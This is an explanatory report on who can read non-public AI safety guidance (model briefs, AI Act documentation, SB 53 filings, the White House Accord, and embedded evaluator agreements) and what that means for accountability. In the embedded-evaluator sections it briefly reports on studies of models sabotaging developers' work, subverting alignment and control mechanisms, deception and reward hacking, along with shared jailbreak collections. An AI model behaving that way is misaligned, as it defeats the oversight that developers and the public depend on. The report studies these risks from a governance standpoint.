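# Non-Public Safety Guidance and Accountability in AI Deployment

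## What non-public safety guidance is and why access to it matters

Non-public safety guidance is material on the safe use of an AI system that is available to the organisations that build or use the system, or to the members of some body, but not to the public. It may consist of instructions, limits, warnings or checklists, and much of it is routine. Access matters because people outside those organisations bear some of the consequences when the guidance is wrong or nobody follows it, but they have no copy to check.

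A hospital that buys predictive software receives non-public safety guidance with it. Epic, a large American supplier of health-records software, also supplies models that run on those records. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) describes one that scores adult patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of dying within a year, so that care teams know whom to approach first about end-of-life planning. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.86 for cancer patients, which means that a randomly chosen patient who died within the year has an 86% chance of being ranked above one who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In the model brief, the documentation customers receive with each model, Epic cautions that the score is not a calibrated probability, so a 60 does not mean a 60% chance of death.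 It also warns that the model may suit cancer patients less well than others, because hospital records do not reliably hold the stage of a cancer in a form the model can use.

An oncologist at a customer hospital can look all this up, but the patient with the score cannot, nor can a journalist who has heard complaints about the model or a university researcher without access to Epic's documentation. Outsiders can read this much about the brief because three Stanford researchers, whose medical centre uses the model, described it in a journal. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) likens model briefs to the package insert that comes with a drug. The contents are comparable, but a package insert, unlike a model brief, is available to anyone.

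### Terms

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI model or system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In the example above, Epic is the developer and the hospital is the deployer. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, makes much the same distinction but uses the term "provider" instead of "developer". Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a company that has someone else build a system and then sells it under its own name is also a provider, and a person who uses AI outside work is not a deployer.

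The roles of developer and deployer can overlap. A deployer that fine-tunes a model (trains it further, usually on its own data) becomes partly a developer, according to *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency. The agency wants developers to tell deployers what a system is for, and deployers to tell developers what happened when they used it. Safety guidance is information that developers give to deployers. The patient has no part in this exchange. *Recital 13 Deployer* (ai-act-law.eu), from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, acknowledges that use of a system may affect persons other than the deployer. The nonprofit Partnership on AI calls such people "affected users" in *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, and its example is patients, with doctors as the consumers of medical AI.

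Marchant's *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence* defines soft law as instruments that set substantive expectations but that governments cannot directly enforce, such as codes of conduct, private standards and professional guidelines. One example is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their obligations under the AI Act. They can also show compliance in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. That code is public, while many confidential documents, such as contracts, are legally binding. Whether the public can read a rule is therefore separate from whether anyone can enforce it, but public access can affect compliance. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from BIICL, a British institute for international law, attributes compliance with soft law to reputational incentives,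 public scrutiny and internal corporate governance. If nobody outside an organisation can read a code, compliance has to depend mostly on internal governance.

Scholars of public administration use the word "accountability" more narrowly than people do in speeches. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Courts, parliaments and even journalists can serve as forums, and the consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. For example, a hospital that must explain to a court why its staff overrode an alert is accountable to that court. Bovens treats transparency as a prerequisite for accountability because it can supply a forum with the information it needs, but it is not sufficient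 because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

Under this definition, keeping the model brief confidential does not remove all accountability, because Epic still answers to a forum of hospital customers. They can read the brief's claims, question them and, at least in principle, switch to another vendor. But confidentiality makes it much harder for patients, or people acting for them, to ask the same questions.

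Outside scrutiny is checking by people who neither wrote the guidance nor work under it, such as researchers, journalists, courts, regulators and those affected. It includes a reporter testing a chatbot against the company's own safety rules, but not a hospital's quality team. The Stanford researchers are a borderline case because they worked at a deployer and then published their work openly. Access also varies in degree. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe anyway risk losing access or facing legal threats. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes audits of leading AI companies based on secure access to confidential material, says that when outside assessors see non-public information, the developer can still substantially influence the timing,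 scope and publication of their work.

### Four forms of non-public guidance

Employees write a company's internal rulebook for how a system should behave, and only employees and contractors read it. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the rules for its chatbots, according to Global News's account of a Reuters review. Only the people who work from a rulebook can therefore notice its errors, and some of them may have helped write it. Outsiders see only the chatbot's answers. When an answer is objectionable, they cannot tell whether the system broke a rule or followed one, and the two problems need different fixes.

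A developer can share documentation with deployers through a customer login. Epic keeps accuracy measurements and information on model training on a customer website, the UserWeb. When researchers described the workings of one of its models as a company secret, Epic replied that the material was "available to our customers", in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Under Epic's *UserWeb Terms of Use* (2025), those customers agree not to disclose confidential information from the site, or give it to a chatbot such as ChatGPT, except as needed for their organisation's proper use of the software. The terms also exempt communications that a federal rule on health software protects.

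The same terms oblige users to "review, modify, and validate" what they find there before relying on it in their own setting, so the hospital must check what it reads. Its records of what happened to its own patients are a great advantage in doing this, but a hospital with no data scientists may be unable to do much with them.

EU law will require this type of documentation for high-risk AI systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the developer must supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. These must include the accuracy a deployer can expect, known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect that accuracy, foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures for human oversight. The article takes effect in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*.

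Competitors often write the material that an industry body circulates to its members. *FMF Information Sharing*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of companies that build the most advanced AI models, reports that its member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. They have since exchanged collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards) and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that it has also used the agreement to develop practice documents on how models should handle biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. The Forum considers some of its tools and resources "too sensitive to release publicly". The readers who could catch a mistake are engineers at rival firms, who may well be better at it than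 almost anyone outside. But they also share some interests, and might not see a rule that is too lenient on all of them as an error.

Membership organisations can still make their guidance public. The California Hospital Association's *Guidance on Responsible Use of AI in Health Care Now Available* is a notice about guidance from two other bodies, and most of the notice is open only to members. One of those bodies, the Coalition for Health AI, has made its own playbooks for governing AI in health centres openly available. Partnership on AI went further and invited public comments on its deployment guidance before revising it.

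Documents filed confidentially with a regulator come from the developer and go to a few officials. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides for this in the case of the largest developers, those with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its own models, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law does not apply to them. Legislators gave their reason in the bill: disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. (A summary of this sort is a report on risk more than an instruction for use. It belongs here because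 it can contain the limits and warnings that an outsider would want to see.)

Apart from those officials, only the developer's own staff can notice an error in such a filing. The bill gives some protection to those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, they may tell the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

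Under the same bill, a single document can be partly public. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, but they may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

In all four forms, the people who can read the guidance are often not the people who can see its effects. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar point about AI systems themselves: internal teams have the deepest technical access, outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may never come up in controlled tests, and no single actor sees everything. An error that people can recognise only by knowing both the guidance and its effects can persist for a long time, even if everyone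 involved is competent and honest.

### Three separate questions

Keeping safety guidance from the public could reduce outside scrutiny, make the guidance itself worse, or lead to more harm. These three claims are easy to conflate, but each needs its own evidence. Evidence that outsiders cannot check the guidance, for example, does not show that the guidance is bad or that people are being hurt.

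Suppose the mortality score is too low for a woman with advanced cancer, and nobody talks to her in time about the care she would want. To blame confidentiality, you would have to show that an outsider with the brief would have spotted the problem, that Epic or the hospital would have acted on it, and that her oncologist would then have done something different. But Epic had already put a warning about cancer patients in the brief, and the hospital could read it. If the warning never reached the oncologist, the failure happened inside the hospital. Publication might still have helped, because her family could have found the warning and asked about it, but it might also have changed nothing.

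A document can be good even if it is secret, and publishing it does not ensure that anyone uses it. Engineers from several firms may have critiqued a checklist in private, and its users may follow it closely, without anyone else ever seeing it. A company may also post a safety framework on its website that the teams releasing its products never open. Secrecy could improve or worsen quality, since writers who expect no outside readers may be franker about what their system does badly, or they may get careless. Publishing some documents, such as a working set of jailbreaks, would do harm directly.

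Weak enforcement and poor content cause problems whether or not the public can read the document, which makes the effect of confidentiality hard to isolate. When a confidential voluntary code fails, the fair comparison is with a public voluntary code. A public law backed by fines might work better because of the fines rather than because it is public.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence settles all three questions. Laws, contracts and terms of use establish who may read a document, but not whether anyone does. Theory can identify the conditions under which secrecy would help or hurt, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments that compare public with private reporting come closest to isolating the effect of publicity, though results from other fields apply to AI only by analogy. Studies of voluntary codes and checklists help to separate the effects of secrecy from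 those of weak enforcement, because a code can be public and still have no sanctions behind it. Audits of what AI companies publish measure gaps in disclosure, but cannot show whether a company has a good private document, a bad one or none. In hospitals, researchers can compare a vendor's stated accuracy with the results of an external validation, which tests the model on data from places or times other than those its developer used. This checks the documentation directly, but does not show whether a public version would have been more accurate. Case histories from AI, cars, aircraft and nuclear power can trace how particular guidance contributed to a particular outcome. They are also the most exposed to selection effects, because confidential guidance tends to become public after something has gone wrong, while guidance that worked mostly remains confidential.

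## Who can see AI safety guidance today

In December 2026, anyone can read the largest AI developers' safety frameworks, a short description of each new model's intended uses, and whatever the companies allow outside evaluators to publish. More detailed documents go to customers, competitors or regulators. Laws determine some of who sees what, and voluntary commitments and private contracts determine much of the rest.

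### Documentation under the AI Act

The AI Act treats a finished system, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, separately from the general-purpose model that may be inside it. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The developer of a finished system must give deployers the instructions for use described above only if the system is high-risk. High-risk systems include those for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain products that the EU already regulates for safety, such as medical devices.

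Amendments in 2026, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the Annex III uses, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until the duties take effect, a European employer who wants accuracy figures for its hiring tool has to get them through its contract with the vendor.

The instructions for many systems will be public, even though Article 13 names only deployers as recipients. Article 49 requires developers to register most Annex III systems in an EU database, Annex VIII requires them to include electronic instructions for use, and Article 71 opens the database to the public. This is the closest thing in AI law to a drug's package insert. A rejected job applicant, for example, should be able to look up the hiring tool's instructions and ask whether the employer followed them.

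This duty has large exceptions. Developers of systems for law enforcement, migration and border control do not have to enter the instructions, and systems for critical infrastructure go into national registers instead. The duty also does not cover AI in regulated products, so a patient assessed by diagnostic software will usually have less access to the instructions than the job applicant. Under Article 86, people subject to certain decisions based on an Annex III system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but they have no right to see its documentation.

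The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. Developers of models on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Under Article 53, a model's developer must keep technical documentation that covers training, testing and evaluation results. The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities can request this documentation but must keep it confidential. The developer must also give information to companies that build the model into their own products. Annex XII lists the minimum: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, its input and output formats, the technical means of integrating it, and the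 type and origin of its training data. The information should let those companies understand the model's capabilities and limitations, though the developer may protect trade secrets. The public is entitled only to a summary of the content used for training.

The Annex XII list does not include evaluation results. Suppose a start-up builds a chatbot for patients on another company's model and sells it to a clinic. The regulator can ask the model's developer how the model did in tests of medical advice, but the start-up has no express right to those results. It has to work out the model's limitations from a more general description or run its own tests, and the clinic then relies on what the start-up found. A limitation that the developer did not disclose to the start-up can therefore affect patients even if everyone followed the rules.

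(Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence escape most of these duties unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. To qualify they must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use.)

### The Code of Practice

The general-purpose AI Code of Practice turns these duties into specific commitments. Its transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, with each entry marked for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories agree to publish contact details so that these readers can request the information. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing some of it, but leaves the decision to them.

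The safety and security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories write a framework describing how they assess and limit such risks, then a Model Report for each model explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. The AI Office, a European regulator, receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, and normally receives the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market.

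Outsiders get summarised versions, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Signatories may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The company initially decides whether publication is necessary and what to remove. Outsiders who suspect that a summary is flattering cannot check it against the full version, but the AI Office can.

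Signing is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI, the maker of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that don't sign must still provide the documentation that the Act requires.

### Technical standards and the Public.Resource.Org ruling

Much of the detail on how to build a high-risk system properly will come from technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and standards that carry it are called harmonised standards. National standards bodies usually sell them, so the public could have to pay to read the rules that regulators apply.

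Two non-profit organisations asked the European Commission for access to four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On March 5, 2024, the EU's Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (C-588/21 P).

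The Court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because products that follow it are presumed to meet the law's requirements. It reasoned that people must be able to find out what the law requires of them and check whether a product they use complies. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure, even if disclosure hurt the standards bodies' sales. The Court did not decide whether standards can be protected by copyright, although its Advocate General had advised that harmonised standards should not be.

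A patient group or a journalist should therefore be able to obtain a harmonised AI standard from the Commission without paying. They would have to ask for it, because the judgment concerned a refused request and did not order the Commission to post every standard online. They might also lack the right to republish it. Drafts do not yet have the legal effect on which the Court relied, and neither do ordinary commercial standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within organisations, unless the EU adopts them as harmonised standards.

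The ruling is of little help to anyone seeking a company's own safety documents. The Commission also holds the Model Reports in the AI Office's files, so someone could request one under the same access law. But a Model Report is a company's account of its own product and creates no presumption of conformity for others, so the requester would need a different argument for overriding the company's commercial interests. Confidentiality clauses also restrict access much more than paywalls do, since a critic with a modest budget can buy a standard and publish an analysis of it, but no member of the public can buy a Model Report.

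### California's published frameworks and confidential filings

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes publication the default. Unlike the Code of Practice, it generally requires large developers to explain the cuts they make in their published frameworks. Readers should therefore learn that something was removed and why, though they may not learn what it said.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions or conditions on its use, which are a form of safety guidance. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Their statements about catastrophic risk must not be materially false or misleading. The state's Attorney General can enforce these requirements by seeking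 penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 covers a much narrower range of harms than the AI Act. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The law would rarely cover guidance on keeping a chatbot from giving bad medical advice.

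Two kinds of filing stay confidential. One is the summary of risks from a developer's internal use of its own models, described earlier. The other is the report of a critical safety incident, which a developer must send to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. Outsiders may learn from it that a type of failure is becoming more common, but they will find it hard to connect the failure to a particular company's guidance.

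### The White House Accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

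The Accord had no deadlines until early December, when the companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

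None of these five commitments requires a company to publish its standards or its auditor's report, so a company could keep even a damning report private without breaking them. The roadmap is the only item a company must announce. The standards are described as internal, so by default employees, the auditor and the board committee will read them. A company could publish more, and the government could ask it to. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, which might also read the standards.

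Some audits will still produce public reports, because the companies have agreed to that separately. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their work with outside evaluators to the Accord, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). How much the public learns from an audit therefore depends on the company's contract with its evaluator.

### Sharing among members of the Frontier Model Forum

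The Frontier Model Forum's public descriptions of its members' information-sharing agreement leave open the terms that matter most for accountability: whether a member must share a serious problem, how quickly, whether the recipients may warn their own customers or a regulator, and what happens to a member that withholds one.

If one Forum member finds a jailbreak that also works on its competitors' models, a private warning gives every member time to fix the problem before attackers learn of it. Publishing the jailbreak immediately would be reckless. But a hospital running a chatbot on one of those models may not hear about it, even if the hospital could switch off the affected feature for a week. The public cannot tell whether or how quickly the members fixed it. Security researchers often handle this conflict by disclosing a flaw privately first, then publicly once there has been time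 for a fix. The Forum publishes some general findings and practice documents, but it has announced no rule that exchanged material becomes public after a set period.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has continuing access inside an AI company under an agreement that limits what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Under this arrangement, evaluators can read that information and report their conclusions.

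Earlier in the year, before the current agreements, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had already reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It also assessed the redactions, and its criteria included their scope and stated justification. The public could therefore read a second opinion on both the redacted and the visible passages.

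#### Scope

The agreement Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026 goes further. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can examine the company's practices as well as its models, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

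OpenAI's four agreements, announced on November 16, cover more organisations but give each a narrower task. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The team will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them, and whether anyone would notice. METR will first look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work.

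Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has been unusually open about the terms of its access to OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's staff will see a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read their raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

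That last point is the main complaint about the programme. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily.

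#### Publication, redaction and delay

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to redact information in categories fixed in advance, and Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of them. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

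At OpenAI, evaluators write their own reports, but the company reads them first and can ask for redactions. Apollo Research's terms allow OpenAI to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo Research may report the refusal. An employee's remark can therefore guide the investigation without appearing in the report.

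Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. For released models, it must accept redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, but it may say whether the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives a complete, unredacted version. The committee is a forum in Bovens's sense. It can read everything and question the company's executives, though it belongs to the organisation that controls the company.

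OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings become public. A short delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that others could exploit. The case for delay is weaker when the finding is that a company's safety tests are inadequate, because customers may be relying on those tests in the meantime.

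Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Each contract sets its own rules, and the company being evaluated is a party to every contract.

#### What access can check and what publication can check

In the public version of an August 2026 report on its pace of research, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its work, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that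 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Nobody could have made this criticism from the public version alone, because its statement was compatible with 1.97 and would have been equally compatible with 1.3. Only someone who had read both documents could see how much information the public one omitted, and that person also needed permission to discuss it.

The same episode shows that when the public relies on such a reader, it cannot check that reader's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, which is broader than the categories announced in October. Its reason, which may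 well be correct, was that the material could speed up other AI developers. But METR also thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently, and no other expert outside Anthropic can examine it. METR did tabulate the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so the public can at least see how much it is taking on trust.

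Evaluators with this kind of access can also find problems that testing a finished model would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can cause serious harm inside a company long before its release, and that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place the company runs it. Someone who has only the published procedure can spot unwise rules in it, but an evaluator on site can also compare it with the logs to see whether staff follow it.

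When guidance is published, people whom no company would think to invite can examine it, and they may notice problems that six evaluators in an office will not have seen. A nurse may recognise that a warning makes no sense on a night shift, and a lawyer for rejected applicants may find that an employer used a hiring tool against its instructions. Anyone can also compare companies' published material and repeat other people's checks without permission. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has similarly said that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods, and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights.

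Evidence from public use can support an insider's conclusion. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Transluce states that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public transparency and oversight.

The tasks that OpenAI has set its four assessors concern training, alignment tests and monitoring inside the company. They do not include checking whether the instructions a developer gives to a hospital or an employer are accurate, or whether anyone there follows them. An embedded assessor could do that work under a different contract, but deployers are still the main outside check on most of the guidance developers give them.

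### Access by document

| Document | Who must receive it | Does the public see it? | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for use of high-risk systems (AI Act, Article 13; from December 2027 or August 2028) | Deployers | Yes for most Annex III uses, through the EU database; no such duty for policing, migration or AI in regulated products | Article 13 provides for no redaction |
| Information for companies building on a general-purpose model (Article 53, Annex XII) | Those companies | Not required | Developer, to protect trade secrets and intellectual property |
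| Technical documentation of a general-purpose model (Article 53) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No | Authorities must keep it confidential |
| Framework and Model Report (Code of Practice) | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Developer, in the public version |
| Harmonised AI standards | Nobody automatically; standards bodies sell them | Yes, on request to the Commission, if courts apply the 2024 ruling | Commission decides on requests |
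| Catastrophic-risk framework and transparency report (SB 53) | The public | Yes | Developer, with a description and reasons |
| Internal-use risk summaries and incident reports (SB 53) | California's Office of Emergency Services | No; anonymised annual report on incidents from 2027 | Exempt from public records requests |
| Minimum internal standards and audit reports (White House Accord) | No recipient outside the company specified | No duty to publish | Company and auditor, by contract |
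| Material exchanged through the Frontier Model Forum | Member firms, on terms not made public | Selected findings and practice documents | Members and the Forum |
| METR's reports on Anthropic | The public | Yes | Anthropic, within categories fixed in advance under the October agreement |
| Apollo Research's reports on OpenAI | The public | Yes, possibly after a delay | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information |
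| Transluce's report on OpenAI | The public; unredacted copy to the Safety and Security Committee | Yes, but nothing on internal-only models | OpenAI may request cuts of non-public information |
| METR's and Goodfire's findings at OpenAI | OpenAI's researchers, in Goodfire's case | In part; Goodfire will publish findings as work progresses | OpenAI, for confidential information |

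## Theory: how secrecy could weaken or strengthen safety guidance

Suppose a hospital uses a tool that scores patients on their risk of getting much worse overnight. In its guidance, the developer tells nurses that they can check less often on patients who score below 30. This is sensible for most patients, but the developer has not noticed that the tool underestimates the risk for those on dialysis, which makes the advice dangerous for them.

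For safety guidance to improve, someone has to spot its mistakes and the developer has to correct them. The advice also has to be written down, and not deleted by lawyers, before anyone can check it. Publication probably makes detection and correction more likely, but it may also lead authors to leave more out. Much of the theoretical dispute is about how large these effects are.

### How publication could help

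More people can look for errors in a public document, including kidney specialists at hospitals that never bought the tool. Most will never open it, but one who does may spot an error because they know something about dialysis that no customer's data team does.

A developer that knows about a mistake may still leave it alone, because corrections cost money and customers have to retrain their staff. The developer can give one hospital's private complaint low priority, but a public complaint from a kidney charity may make other hospitals hesitate to buy. This pressure works only on developers that have a reputation to lose, and a contract with a deadline and a penalty might get the mistake fixed without publicity.

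Publication also lets rivals and courts compare developers' guidance. A competitor whose guidance treats dialysis patients correctly can point this out to buyers, and a judge deciding whether a warning was adequate can look at what other developers wrote. Courts can often order a company to hand over confidential documents, but only after someone brings a case, and it is hard to tell whether a case is worth bringing without having read the documents.

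The last benefit remains even when the guidance contains no mistakes. Suppose the developer corrects it, so that nurses should check dialysis patients every two hours whatever their score. A dialysis patient then goes six hours without a check and dies. If his family have the guidance, they can show that the ward broke a specific rule; otherwise they can say only that six hours seems too long.

### How confidentiality could help

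An engineer who writes "we never tested this on dialysis patients" gives hospitals a useful warning, but a plaintiff's lawyer could also use the sentence as evidence. If the document will be public, a manager may cut it. Aviation authorities offer pilots confidential reporting for much the same reason, since pilots may withhold information that could be used against them.

Firms worry about creating evidence against themselves, but this fear may affect their decisions less than one would expect. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied whether about 3,700 American industrial sites joined ISO 14001, a voluntary international standard for environmental management. Joining usually involves an outside audit, which may uncover legal violations. About 25 states protected firms that promptly disclosed and corrected the violations their audits found, but the study found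 no clear sign that this protection made sites more likely to join. That result could also mean that firms did not trust the protection, which the federal environmental regulator opposed.

When guidance is public, managers can also add more warnings, because a longer list better protects the company from lawsuits. But a nurse will have more trouble finding the warning about dialysis in a list of forty than in a list of four.

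Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. A developer may have spent a lot of money finding out where its tool fails, and publishing the results gives them to its rivals for free. Developers who expect this may do less testing. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models how a warning can spur rivals even if it contains no technical secrets. In the model, an AI company finds evidence of a dangerous capability and can warn the public, which lets defenders prepare. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a rival may take the warning as a sign that it is falling behind, and speed up.

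In the model, the company warns if the cost of preparing the warning is no more than *b* − *Kx*, where *b* is the company's benefit from warning, *K* is its loss if the rival speeds up, and *x* is the chance that the rival does so. Suppose *b* is 10 and *x* is one half. A company with a small lead (*K* = 4) will warn if the cost is 8 or less, while one with a large lead (*K* = 12) will warn only if the cost is 4 or less. The most advanced companies, which are likely to find the most dangerous capabilities, therefore stay silent more often.

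Ding finds that adding a confidential channel can make rivals much less likely to speed up after each public warning, provided the channel keeps the news from them. A confidential filing with California's Office of Emergency Services could do this, but a warning circulated through the Frontier Model Forum would go to the rivals themselves. In the model, a company's voluntary public warnings still reduce the expected risk, even after allowing for the rival's reaction, if its only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would also hurt it. Paying companies to warn can undo this benefit, because they may then issue warnings that do more to speed up the race than to help defenders.

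People who want to get round a system can use its guidance too. If a bank's staff review every transfer that a fraud tool scores above 70, fraudsters who learn the threshold and what raises the score can keep their transfers below it. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) draws on a standard result in information economics that a less precise disclosure can be better than a full one if it prevents gaming and leaves enough detail for accountability. The bank could publish how often the tool wrongly flags honest customers and keep the threshold secret.

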